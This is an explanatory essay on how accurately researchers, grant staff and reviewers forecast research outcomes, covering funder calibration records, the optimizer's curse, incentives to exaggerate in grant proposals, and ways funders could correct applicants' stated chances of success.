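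The number of steps in a project may also matter more than the number of years. Predicting what a research team will find is equally hard whether the team starts now or a year from now. The staff's record is therefore weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be if a funder required them on every proposal, such as forecasts of the chance of reaching a fixed five-year goal.

### Who scored the predictions

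The most serious weakness is that staff usually scored their own predictions. The person who made a grant is normally the one in contact with the grantee, and few other people could tell whether a detailed prediction had come true. Prieto warns that staff may pick easy events or settle ambiguous cases in their own favour without noticing. Of the 94 predictions given a 70% to 80% chance, staff marked 65 as true. If they scored ten of those too generously, the real share would be 59% rather than 69%.

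Open Philanthropy staff could also influence some of the events they predicted. One prediction gave an 80% chance that the organization would want to renew a grant, and the person who wrote it would probably have a say in the renewal.

The scored predictions were not a random sample either. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had not yet scored 487, mostly because they score active grants only when they write up a renewal. They had set aside another 115 as not assessed because the predictions were too vague, would have taken too long to check, or depended on a condition that never arose. A further 57 predictions had no end date, so they could come true but never fail.

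Prieto does not say which way this biases the results, and it is hard to guess. Grants that are candidates for renewal may be going well, so the missing outcomes could be better than average. But if the 487 overdue predictions turned out 20 points too high on average and the scored ones were exactly right, the two groups together would be about eight points too high, still well below the principal investigators' errors.

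Prieto also calls the analysis exploratory, because the hypotheses were formed after the data had been examined. Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published a later review that tests them.

### GiveWell's forecasts

GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and directs donations to them, reported similar results in a smaller review, *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). Its researchers made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and 198 had known outcomes by the time of the review. Events they thought unlikely happened slightly more often than forecast, and likely events happened slightly less often. For example, events given a 10% to 20% chance had an average forecast of 17%, and a quarter of them happened.

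Open Philanthropy's table has the same pattern at both ends. Both groups of staff would have been a little more accurate if they had moved their most extreme forecasts towards 50%. The investigators in the survey erred differently, giving forecasts that were too high on average for every outcome.

GiveWell found that both its own staff and the organisations it funds were too optimistic about how long things would take. In January 2022 it made a grant for chlorine dispensers that let people treat their drinking water, and gave a 60% chance that its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. By then it didn't have enough new data to update the estimate, so it couldn't score the forecast. Delays like this distort the record, because forecasts about punctual projects are scored first. Only 30% of GiveWell's forecasts had an outcome, and the rest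 may include a larger share of late projects.

Neither funder has published its grantees' probability estimates alongside those of its staff. A funder that recorded both for the same milestones could test whether applicants know more than staff or are just more optimistic. Few other organisations could collect this evidence.

### Reviewers' scores at the Novo Nordisk Foundation

Most funders ask reviewers for scores rather than probabilities. A score is still a rough forecast, because a reviewer who prefers one proposal to another presumably expects more from it. An analyst can check whether better scores go with better results, but not whether the scores are calibrated, since a mark of 2 out of 5 does not correspond to any particular success rate.

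Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) report the most detailed test in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*. They obtained 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals that researchers sent to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark between 2012 and 2018. Each reviewer gave a single score from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor) before the committee met, and Franzoni and colleagues sorted the scores into fifths. They then tracked the funded projects' publications, citations, citations adjusted for field and year, and attention in the media and online until the end of 2023, at least five years for each project.

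Only 2,495 of the evaluations concerned proposals that won funding, and only those proposals had results to count. Comparing scores with results among the winners would be misleading, because a proposal that wins despite a terrible score from one reviewer usually has something else in its favour, such as high scores from the others. This may explain a pattern among reviewers whose own research was not especially close to the proposal: the funded projects they had scored worst produced more publications, on average, than the ones they had scored best.

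Franzoni and colleagues handled this with a two-step method that the economist James Heckman published in 1979. The first step uses all the proposals to estimate each one's chance of winning, given its score, the amount requested, the level of competition and other recorded features. The second step compares scores with results among the winners, but adds a term that is larger for proposals that seemed unlikely to win:

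λ = φ(z) / Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the estimated chance of funding and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the same point. A proposal with a 90% chance has a λ of about 0.2, and one with a 10% chance has a λ of about 1.75. In the data, winners with a higher λ tended to achieve more than their score and other features would suggest. The method therefore credits some of a long shot's success to strengths that the score missed.

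The method works well only with a factor that affects funding but not the quality of the research. Franzoni and colleagues used the number of proposals the reviewer had to score that month, which ranged from 1 to 189. Proposals did worse when their reviewers were busy. The assumption that workload is unrelated to research quality is reasonable but not certain, because reviewers are busiest when many researchers apply, and the winners of a crowded round may be stronger. The study adjusts for competition, and an ordinary analysis without the two-step method also found that experts' scores predicted results better than other reviewers' scores did, though no method can show what the rejected proposals would have produced.

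### Close experts and their favourites

Taken together, the reviewers' scores hardly predicted results. Better scores went with slightly more citations, but only weakly, and had no reliable link with the other three measures.

The results changed when Franzoni and colleagues separated reviews by how well the reviewer knew the subject. They used a language model to compare each proposal with the reviewer's publications, and counted the closest quarter of the pairings as expert reviews. An endocrinologist might count as an expert on a proposal about treating pre-diabetes but not on one about brain disorders.

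Experts' scores predicted results. In the model, proposals that an expert placed one fifth lower had about 18% fewer publications and 46% fewer citations. The paper gives 20% and 63% because it reads differences in logarithms as percentages, which exaggerates large effects. Other reviewers' scores had no reliable relation to any of the results. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence over funding, but their scores did not predict results any better.

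Experts nonetheless overrated the proposals they liked best. Franzoni and colleagues measured error as the number of places between the fifth where a reviewer put a proposal and the fifth where its results landed. For citations, experts' top scores were off by 2.2 places on average, compared with 2.0 for other reviewers.

Much of that error comes from how the study measured it. The study ranked scores among all proposals but could rank results only among the winners. About half of the scores for winning proposals were in the top fifth, but only a fifth of the results could be, so many top-scored projects were bound to fall short. A top score matched with a random result would be off by two places on average. The fair comparison is between experts and other reviewers, and that gap was fairly small. It was 0.17 places with citations adjusted for field and year, about the limit of what the data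 can detect.

Franzoni and colleagues also report that experts were more accurate than others when they gave poor scores. The evidence for this is thin, because only 14 expert reviews of funded proposals were in the bottom two fifths. The rest of the claim depends on the statistical model.

There was no sign that experts favoured unusually novel proposals, a preference that might have explained their errors. Experts may overrate the importance of their own field, prefer proposals that agree with what they already believe, or want more money for their area. The data can't distinguish these explanations. The cancer researchers who forecast replications of mouse studies were also more optimistic about subjects on which they had published, so this tendency may not be limited to grant committees.

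The foundation's staff chose reviewers partly for their expertise, so experts may have received the proposals that were easiest to judge. To avoid this problem, Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered an experiment that randomly assigns biomedical scientists to a proposal close to their own work or to one further away, and compares their predictions with what the projects produced. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, planned to finish the experiment in mid-March 2026 and invited outsiders to forecast its result.

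### The dispute over NIH scores

The same question has divided researchers studying the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. *Does peer review choose the best science?* reproduces a 2015 analysis by Danielle Li and Leila Agha of 137,215 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. On average, grants with review scores one standard deviation worse led to 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the research. These differences remained after Li and Agha adjusted for each investigator's past publications, past grants, career stage and institution.

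In 2016 Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed 102,740 of these grants and reached the opposite conclusion, that scores do not predict a project's productivity. Grens reports in *NIH Grant Reviews Don't Predict Success* that they found many projects with relatively poor scores were highly productive. Two earlier and much smaller studies, each covering one NIH institute, had also found no relationship between a funded grant's ranking and its later output.

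Both sides can be right about their numbers, because a difference in averages can be real and still be of little use for predicting how individual grants will do. If citations typically vary between grants by a factor of three in either direction, and a grant with a score one standard deviation worse gets 15% fewer on average, then of two grants whose scores differ by that much, the one with the better score will have more citations only about 54% of the time. An effect of that size is easy to detect across 137,215 grants, but a committee choosing between two proposals would hardly notice it.

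Franzoni and colleagues interpret the two analyses as showing that rankings predicted results for the very best-ranked grants, but predicted them only weakly near the funding cut-off. This weakness matters because committees spend much of their effort on proposals near the cut-off.

All of these NIH analyses cover only funded grants, which makes reviewers look less skilful than they are. Funded grants all have fairly good scores, so the scores vary too little to predict much. If scores and results follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4 among all applicants, the correlation among the top-scoring fifth is only about 0.2. Reviewers may therefore be doing a decent job of rejecting poor proposals even if scores only weakly predict results among funded grants.

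Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed experiments on peer review and found them consistent with reviewers being more reliable at filtering out weak submissions than at ranking strong ones. Li (2017) estimated the quality of rejected NIH proposals from published articles with similar titles, and found that committees with members who knew an applicant's work were better at recognising strong proposals but no better at recognising weak ones. The findings don't directly conflict, because Li was studying what familiarity adds, but they suggest different ways of improving a committee.

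*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) points out that citations reflect only one aspect of quality, the research's impact on other researchers, and reflect even that imperfectly. A reviewer who gave a high score to a careful study that few people cited may have been right about its quality. Funders could avoid some of this ambiguity by asking reviewers for the probability that a project will reach a specific milestone, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress Forecasting* (2024) did for five life science proposals.

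### Judging projects after they finish

Some funders evaluate projects only after they end. The European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of basic research, has asked independent experts to grade finished projects on a scale from scientific breakthrough to no appreciable contribution. Such grades can provide a base rate for how often a funder's projects go well, but they can't show whether anyone forecast the results well.

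Grades given to finished projects don't show on their own how well applicants forecast their success. If experts decide that 70% of a funder's projects made a major advance, applicants who gave themselves a 70% chance on average were right on average, but they were badly overconfident if they said 95% and too modest if they said 50%. Asking applicants afterwards what they had expected would not help much, because people who know how a project turned out tend to remember having predicted the outcome. The funder needs a probability from before the project started and a definition of success that nobody can change later.

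GiveWell's recent reviews of past grants come closer to testing forecasts, because it had written down an expected result for each grant. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, published in July 2025, covers two health programmes in Nigeria. GiveWell had expected a $17 million grant for childhood vaccination to prevent about 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, mainly because each child cost about $20 to enrol rather than $40. It had expected part of a grant for vitamin A supplements to prevent 2,200 deaths and now estimates 450, because fewer children lacked vitamin A than it had assumed and more would have received supplements anyway.

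These errors are large and in opposite directions, but they don't show whether GiveWell was overconfident, because that depends on how sure it was. An estimate of 4,300 deaths would have been a good forecast with a likely range of 2,000 to 9,000, but a poor one with a range of 4,000 to 4,600. The later figures are also estimates, and twelve days after publishing the reviews, GiveWell found a mistake in its calculations and raised its estimate of the deaths prevented by all its vaccination grants to that charity from about 27,000 to about 45,000.

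Grantees are often the only people who know how a project went, and their reports can be wrong even when they try to be careful. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes an example involving a charity's chlorine dispensers. GiveWell had expected about half of the people near a dispenser to use it, and the charity's routine monitoring raised no concerns. A separate study in Kenya then found much lower use. GiveWell paid an outside group to repeat the charity's checks in the same places, and concluded that only about a sixth of people were using the dispensers. The charity's field teams had departed from the written procedure in several small ways, such as in how they chose households and read the chlorine tests, and the errors compounded.

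A funder that had scored its forecast against the charity's own figures would have marked it as roughly correct. Small funders can seldom afford an independent check. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grants programme that relies on grantees to describe their own progress, and its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* notes that many had not sent an update. Some had not seen the email, but if failed projects are also less likely to reply, a success rate based on the replies will be too high.

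## Why stated chances run high: selection, incentives and belief

Most studies that compared researchers' forecasts of their own projects with the results found the forecasts too high. There are three main explanations. Researchers may tend to work on the projects whose chances they happen to have overestimated (selection). They may state a higher chance than they believe because it helps them (incentive). Or they may sincerely believe their chances are higher than they are (belief). All three can be true at once, but they predict different patterns in the evidence.

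### How choosing a project inflates its estimate

Suppose a researcher has ten ideas, each with a true 30% chance of working. The researcher's estimates are unbiased but noisy, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the researcher picks the idea with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 45% on average, although the idea still has a 30% chance. Selection produces this gap even when the researcher is honest.

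| Ideas considered | Average estimate for the chosen idea | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30% |
| 2 | 35.6% | 30% |
| 3 | 38.5% | 30% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 30% |
| 10 | 45.4% | 30% |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs whenever someone picks the option with the highest noisy estimate. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as the truly best project's estimate, and its true chance is no higher. Its error (the estimate minus the true chance) is therefore at least as large as the truly best project's error, which averages zero.

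The effect is largest when the options are equally good, because then only noise separates them. If three ideas have true chances of 20%, 30% and 40%, with the same noise as before, the researcher picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen idea by 5.4 points on average. If the chances are 10%, 30% and 50%, the overestimate is 2.1 points. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced original figures that were too small because of a simulation error. The effect also shrinks when the estimates share the same errors. A laboratory whose ideas all depend on one new technique may overrate the technique, but that raises every estimate and does not affect which idea it chooses.

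Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose the ideas' true chances vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. If a researcher picks the idea with the highest of ten estimates, that estimate averages about 52%, while the idea's true chance averages about 41%. The choice is good, since 41% is much better than 30%, but the estimate is 11 points too high on average. Moving it halfway back to 30% corrects this, and Kahneman and Tversky's formula for completion times makes a similar adjustment. Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know what to expect beforehand. A researcher who has tried only a few similar ideas cannot easily say how often they work.

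Some people will see no reason to lower their forecasts. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, considers rational people who start with different beliefs. Suppose one researcher gives method X a 60% chance of success and method Y a 40% chance, and a colleague thinks the reverse. Each works on the method they favour and forecasts 60%, while an outsider who averages their views would give both projects 50%. Each researcher would give the other's project only 40%, so each thinks the other is overoptimistic.

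In Van den Steen's model, such people also credit their successes to their own choices and blame outside factors for their failures, much as the Waterloo students treated their late essays as exceptions. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002), an earlier version of this work, adds that these biases hinder learning, so experience may not correct the optimism.

### Selection by funders

A funder that prefers proposals with high estimates adds a second round of selection. In *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved that honest errors do not cancel out among the projects that a decision maker selects. They were responding to the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who had found that road and railway projects usually cost more and attract less traffic than forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that promoters must be misrepresenting the projects,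 because honest errors would cancel out on average.

Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated the effect of selection using 461 proposed Swedish transport investments. They treated the published costs and benefits as true and added unbiased noise to produce the planner's estimates. The planner then picked the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. With noise of about 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than estimated, and the planner overestimated their benefits by about as much. With noise of 50%, both errors were about 30%. Studies of real transport projects have found average cost overruns of between 0% and 50%, so selection could produce overruns of that size without any dishonesty. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that promoters may still lie, but argue that overruns don't prove it.

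A planner who responds to disappointing results by requiring higher estimates makes the bias worse, because higher estimates are more inflated by chance errors. The chosen projects are still better than average, and they improve as the requirement rises. Selection can therefore explain why funded projects disappoint even when the funder has chosen sensibly.

### What an applicant gains by exaggerating

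An applicant who knows that a project has a 40% chance of success may still write 80%. A simple model predicts how much applicants will exaggerate. An applicant believes the chance of success is p and states r. The funder approves the proposal with probability r, and the grant is worth G to the applicant. Once the outcome is known, the applicant loses L times the squared error, so someone who states 100% and fails loses L.

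If the penalty applies whether or not the funder approves the proposal, the applicant's expected payoff is

rG − L[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)].

Each extra point on r adds the same amount to the expected value of the grant, but the extra penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny because the error is squared. Some exaggeration therefore always pays. The payoff is highest at

r = p + G/(2L), or 1 if that is larger.

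With G = L and p = 0.4, an applicant does best by stating 0.9. To limit the exaggeration to 0.05, the funder would need L = 10G, a maximum penalty ten times the value of the grant. With no penalty, every applicant would do best to state 100%, and the funder would learn nothing from the stated chances.

A funder usually sees results only for the projects it funds, so a more realistic penalty applies only to those. The expected payoff is then r × {G − L[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)]}. With G = L and p = 0.4, the stated chance that maximizes this payoff is about 0.79. It is lower than the 0.9 found when the penalty applies to every project, because stating a higher chance now also makes the penalty more likely to apply.

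| Maximum penalty L | Best statement if the penalty always applies | Best statement if it applies only to funded projects |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the grant's value | 90% | 79% |
| Twice the grant's value | 65% | 59% |
| Four times | 53%, but applying isn't worth it | 41% |
| Ten times | 45%, but applying isn't worth it | Applying isn't worth it |

The table, which is for an applicant who believes the chance of success is 40%, shows that a funder cannot simply raise the penalty until people are honest. When the penalty applies only to funded projects, an applicant gains by exaggerating whenever G is larger than Lp(1 − p), the penalty an honest applicant would expect. An honest applicant would want the grant under the same condition. At p = 0.4, G equals the expected penalty when L is about 4.2 times G. If L is any larger, the applicant is better off not applying.

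Exaggeration also distorts the ranking of proposals, because applicants differ in how much they need the money and how much they fear being wrong. If the penalty always applies, an applicant who believes the chance of success is 30% and has G/(2L) = 0.4 states 70%, while one who believes it is 50% and has G/(2L) = 0.1 states 60%, so the weaker project looks stronger.

A fixed cut-off changes who exaggerates, because only applicants who believe their chances are below it have a reason to. Suppose a funder approves every proposal with a stated chance of success of 60% or above. An applicant who believes the chance is 50% gains the whole grant by stating 60%, which raises the expected penalty only from 0.25L to 0.26L, where L is the maximum penalty. If L were ten times the grant, the expected penalty would be 2.6 times the grant, and this applicant would not apply at all. But any penalty low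 enough to make applying worthwhile is too low to stop the exaggeration.

### Why honest scoring rules fail when money is at stake

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecaster cares about nothing except the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. A weather forecaster related to the hall's owner has a reason to overstate the chance of rain, and a scoring rule that ignores this interest cannot guarantee an honest forecast.

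Boutilier's solution is to reduce the forecaster's payment by whatever they gain from the decision. In the grant model, the funder would subtract G from the score of everyone it funds, so that only the squared error affects what applicants forecast. This works in theory, but it would take back the grant's entire value to the applicant.

The funder would also have to know what the grant is worth to each applicant. Boutilier shows that if the funder knows this only to within some margin, the gain from lying can be kept within the same margin. Honest applicants might still refuse to take part unless the funder compensated them for grants they did not get. Boutilier therefore suggests asking experts whose interest in the decision is small or matches the decision maker's. Keeping the decision rule secret reduces the temptation to lie but does not remove it.

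Scoring can reward dishonest forecasts even from a reviewer with no stake in the grant, if the funder sees results only for the proposals it picks. Suppose a reviewer earns 1 minus the squared error on whichever of two proposals the funder chooses, and the funder always chooses the one with the higher forecast. The reviewer believes that the proposals have a 50% and a 10% chance of success. If the reviewer forecasts honestly, the funder picks the first, and the reviewer expects to earn 0.75. If the reviewer instead states 5% for the first, the funder picks the second, which is worse, but the reviewer expects to earn 0.91 because its outcome is easier to predict.

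*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that no scoring rule reliably produces honest forecasts when the decision maker always picks the top-rated option. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists known remedies, such as choosing at random with some chance for every option, or scoring forecasts against a substitute outcome that does not depend on the decision. Holzmeister and colleagues used the first remedy when they replicated two randomly chosen studies and multiplied the payoffs. Random choice solves the problem for reviewers, but an applicant who gains from the grant would still have a reason to exaggerate.

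### How people come to believe too high a number

An applicant can also overstate a project's chances sincerely. One cause is the inside view, which means forecasting from the plan and leaving out most of what could go wrong. Another is probably the published record. Failed projects seldom appear in print, so a researcher who judges a new idea by similar ideas in the literature will see mainly the ones that worked.

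Optimism may also bring enough pleasure to outweigh the harm it does. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, model people who enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, and whose beliefs balance that enjoyment against the harm from worse decisions. If raising a belief by b gives pleasure ab and does harm cb², a small bias brings noticeable pleasure and very little harm, and the best bias is a/(2c), which is always above zero. This has the same form as the applicant's best exaggeration, with pleasure in place of the grant, but here the person believes the inflated number. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, in *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, apply the same trade-off to how people spread their work on a project over time.

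Lemoine (2024) shows that even perfectly rational people who learn from their own successes and failures still misjudge their ability on average. They may be overconfident or underconfident, depending on how they think effort and luck interact. Someone who thinks hard work makes results predictable learns a lot about their ability from a failure, while someone who attributes results to chance learns little.

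### Whether optimism is useful

Some writers argue that researchers need to overrate their work to persist with hard problems. Kahneman called optimistic bias "both a blessing and a risk". Xconomy's *Nine Lessons for Innovators from a Nobel Prize-Winning Psychologist* (2013) quotes him as writing that someone without "a delusional sense of significance" will wilt when small failures are many and successes are rare.

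This observation is about successful scientists, so it leaves out optimists who spent their careers on dead ends. It also concerns how important the work is, not how likely it is to succeed. A researcher can correctly believe that a project has a 10% chance of success and still pursue it because success would be worth more than ten times the cost. Overrating the value of success would encourage persistence as effectively as overrating its probability, without making the forecast less accurate.

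The economist Albert Hirschman made a more general argument in 1967, which he called the principle of the Hiding Hand. As *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), by Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein, describes it, people start difficult projects because they underestimate the difficulties, but the projects typically succeed because people underestimate their own ability to solve problems by even more. Hirschman thought this especially valuable where planners are too cautious. For example, if a researcher only starts projects with at least a 50% chance of success, but a 30% chance would make a project worthwhile, overestimating by 20 points cancels out the excess caution.

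Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's principle on 2,062 investment projects in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018) and found the pattern in about a fifth of them. Hirschman's own evidence came from 11 projects, and several that he counted as successes failed soon afterwards, including a paper mill in Pakistan. Lavagnon Ika, a critic of Flyvbjerg's test, surveyed World Bank supervisors about 161 projects and found Hirschman's pattern four times as common as the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg replied that Ika had relied on the supervisors' memories and had counted four of the seven points on the rating scale as success, so random answers would have favoured Hirschman.

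Flyvbjerg's evidence is better, but it does not settle the matter for research. It counts projects, and a few very large successes could outweigh many failures. A project can also fall short of its forecast and still have been worth starting. Other critics argued that more projects would prove worthwhile if wider benefits were counted, but Flyvbjerg cites a review that put these, where they exist, at typically 10% to 20% of a transport project's benefits.

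Another argument is that science as a whole benefits when researchers overrate their own ideas, because otherwise they would all work on the same promising one. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) gives this some support. In its simulated communities, researchers who strongly preferred to copy apparently successful theories explored a narrow range of them, which made better ones harder to find. But researchers can decline to copy a popular theory without overestimating their own.

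Competition for credit can also lead researchers to try different approaches. Suppose ten researchers share the credit for an approach with a 60% chance of success, so each can expect 6% of the credit on average. An accurate forecaster would do better working alone on an approach with a 30% chance. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, modelled such choices and found that self-interest can distribute researchers efficiently across problems, though it does not always do so. Researchers can therefore pursue a variety of approaches without being overoptimistic, although overoptimism might sometimes help.

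Optimism also has drawbacks that its defenders tend to leave out. Kahneman's textbook team worked for eight years on a book that nobody used. Scientific American reports Kahneman's account of a study in which the chief financial officers who were most confident about the stock market were also overconfident about their own firms, and those firms took more risks.

### Findings that separate the explanations

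People would forecast accurately on tasks they had not chosen if selection were the only cause, and when nothing depended on the answer if incentives were the only cause.

| Situation | Selection alone | Incentive alone | Sincere overoptimism | What studies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else chose the task | Accurate | Too high if the answer brings a reward | Too high | Students given a computer tutorial, and AI models given programming tasks, were too optimistic |
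| No money depends on the answer | Too high | Accurate | Too high | Trial investigators and NeurIPS authors were far too optimistic |
| The forecaster has no part in the project | Accurate | Accurate | Depends on the cause | Oncologists were slightly pessimistic about trials; replication traders were too optimistic |

The tutorial study is strong evidence for sincere overoptimism, because every student had the same task and early forecasts earned them nothing. The surveys of trial investigators and NeurIPS authors are evidence that incentives don't fully explain the high forecasts. Neither survey could affect a grant or a decision on a paper, yet the average forecast was 59 percentage points too high for trials closing on time and 42 points too high for papers being accepted.

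Selection may still explain part of these gaps, since investigators and authors had chosen their projects. Selection mainly inflates the estimates people base their choices on, and investigators presumably pick a trial because they expect the treatment to work, not because they expect the trial to close on schedule. Selection should therefore inflate forecasts of positive results most. But in the trial survey, those forecasts were the least inflated, at 16 points too high, compared with 36 for recruitment and 59 for timing.

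Selection alone could account for the 16-point gap in forecasts of results. If researchers choose among ten equally good ideas by picking the one with the highest estimate, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the chosen estimate will be about 16 points too high on average. Selection is a poor explanation for the 59-point gap in forecasts of deadlines, because producing a gap that large would take an implausibly large standard deviation of about 38 points.

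A more direct test would compare researchers who had considered ten ideas with researchers who had only one. Eliasson and Fosgerau found that the bias grows as selection becomes stricter, so the first group should overestimate more. The surveys did not ask how many ideas each person had considered.

Traders in replication markets were too optimistic about work they neither chose nor carried out. In the first four projects, their prices overestimated the chance of replication by an average of 14 percentage points. Journals had selected the findings mostly for being positive, and the traders did not allow for this enough. Researchers who rely on the same literature when planning their own work would make the same mistake.

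The evidence on incentives is mostly indirect. Hospitals competing to join a trial often overstate how many patients they can recruit, and investigators sometimes choose the treatment effect they assume to suit the number of patients they can afford. The clearest test would compare the chances of success researchers state in a proposal with those they give anonymously, but no such study of grant applicants seems to exist.

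Even that comparison might understate the effect of incentives. Flyvbjerg says that promoters who repeat a false claim often enough may come to believe it. An applicant who has spent months persuading a funder that a project will work could then give the same inflated number in private.

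## Whether grantmakers should rely on applicants' stated probabilities

A grantmaker can accept an applicant's stated probability of success, correct it, use it only to rank proposals, ignore it, or ask someone else for a forecast. The best choice depends partly on what the applicant is forecasting, because researchers have forecast their results much better than their finishing dates.

### Accepting or ignoring the number

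A funder that had relied on the trial investigators' forecasts would have expected about 14 of every 20 trials to close on time, but about three did. Forecasts are occasionally about right on average, as they were at Mansfield's medicine company, and accepting an applicant's stated probability takes no extra work.

Grantmakers lose almost nothing by ignoring an applicant's stated probability of meeting a date. The investigators' forecasts of timing barely separated punctual trials from late ones, so a funder would do better to look up how late its own past projects ran. Forecasts of results are more useful, because the investigators could partly tell which of their trials would succeed.

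Some funders doubt that anyone can forecast research well enough to choose between good proposals. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that review scores use arbitrary scales and predict later citations poorly. New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding some grants by partial lottery in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019. In a partial lottery, chance decides some of the awards, but a proposal's odds depend on its reviews, so applicants may still exaggerate to impress the reviewers.

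### Using only the ranking

Ranking different applicants by their stated chances of success is unreliable, because some exaggerate more than others. Rankings are more trustworthy when one person makes all the comparisons, as when ICML authors ranked their own papers. A funder could ask each applicant to order the aims of a proposal from most to least likely to succeed. The order would show where the project needs a backup plan, but it would not help the funder choose between applicants. If the funder began cutting the lowest-ranked aim from budgets, applicants would stop ranking honestly and put their cheapest aim last.

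### Correcting the number

Suppose a funder has 80 finished projects. The applicants had given them an average 70% chance of success, and 32 succeeded (40%). The funder sorts the projects by stated chance and splits the list in half. In the upper half, the average forecast was 90% and 20 of the 40 projects succeeded (50%). In the lower half, the average forecast was 50% and 12 succeeded (30%). An extra 40 points of stated chance went with an extra 20 points of actual success, so each stated point is worth half a point. The funder can therefore use the rule

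corrected chance = 40% + 0.5 × (stated chance − 70%).

A new applicant who states 80% gets a corrected chance of 45%, and one who states 50% gets 30%.

The rule compares each forecast with the average forecast, not with the base rate. If the funder used Kahneman and Tversky's formula instead, it would move the 80% forecast halfway towards the 40% base rate and get 60%. That is 15 points too high, because the formula assumes that forecasts are right on average.

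The funder can estimate the base rate in its rule much more precisely than the value of a stated point. The base rate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 points. The 20-point gap between the halves has a standard error of about 11, so a stated point could be worth anywhere from almost nothing to a full point. With a record this small, a cautious funder might count each stated point as a quarter of a point, which would give the applicant who stated 80% a corrected chance of 42.5%, close to the base rate.

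Applicants who learn the rule have a reason to inflate their forecasts further, because stating 100% instead of 80% raises the corrected chance from 45% to 55%. Suppose they all add 15 points to their forecasts. The funder will overrate every project by 7.5 points until the new projects finish, which may take five years. It will then replace the 70% in its rule with 85%. An applicant who still states 80% will now get 37.5%, which is below average, so candid applicants will have to inflate their forecasts to keep up. Because nobody can state more than 100%, the forecasts will eventually bunch near the top, and the funder will no longer be able to use them to tell projects apart. It will still know the base rate, which applicants cannot change by exaggerating.

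No funder seems to have published a correction of this kind for its applicants' forecasts.

### Asking someone else

Outsiders usually have less to gain from a high forecast, but they are often too optimistic as well. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts of 100 social science projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments, but the average forecast for each project predicted the actual effect quite well. A funder could therefore lower all such forecasts and still use them to rank projects. Franzoni and colleagues, who studied expert reviewers at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, similarly advise funders to take very positive opinions "with a grain of salt".

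Outsiders also have less information when they read a proposal than a finished paper. In *Using an Open Science Checklist in Grant Proposal Reviews to Predict Reproducibility*, two groups of mock referees read grant proposals and predicted whether the main findings of the resulting papers could be reproduced. Only seven of the 101 papers passed the reproducibility test. A referee who always predicted failure would have been right 93% of the time, so a high share of correct predictions would not have shown skill.

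### Judging success and value separately

Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, propose that reviewers forecast a project's chance of success separately from judging the value of that success. Each reviewer lists the project's main outcome and any secondary one, scores the value of each from 0 to 100, and gives each a probability. For an experiment, this probability is the chance that the effect exists multiplied by the chance that the method would find it if it did. If these are 60% and 50%, the chance of success is 30%.

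The funder multiplies each project's value by its probability of success, so reviewers never give an overall score. A project valued at 90 points with a 20% chance of success has an expected value of 18, slightly more than the 16 for a project valued at 20 points with an 80% chance. By contrast, NIH reviewers score five criteria and then give an overall score without a formula. Franzoni and Stephan argue that this lets a reviewer dismiss a valuable project because it seems unlikely to work.

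They include secondary outcomes because research often has benefits beyond its main goal. Their example is IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice for particles called neutrinos. The team first placed its instruments too shallow, where bubbles scattered the light, and then realised that it had built by far the most sensitive supernova detector on Earth.

If the value of achieving both outcomes is the sum of their separate values, the calculation is

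expected value = u₁P₁ + u₂P₂,

where u is an outcome's value and P is its total chance of happening. With values of 60 and 30 and chances of 50% and 40%, the answer is 42. The published formulas give different answers. Franzoni and Stephan add a further term, (u₁ + u₂)P₁P₂, which counts the case where both outcomes happen twice and raises the answer to 60. Wu and Dworkin, in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, subtract the same term because of a slip in the algebra, which lowers the answer to 24. A funder that used either formula would misjudge proposals with two independent goals.

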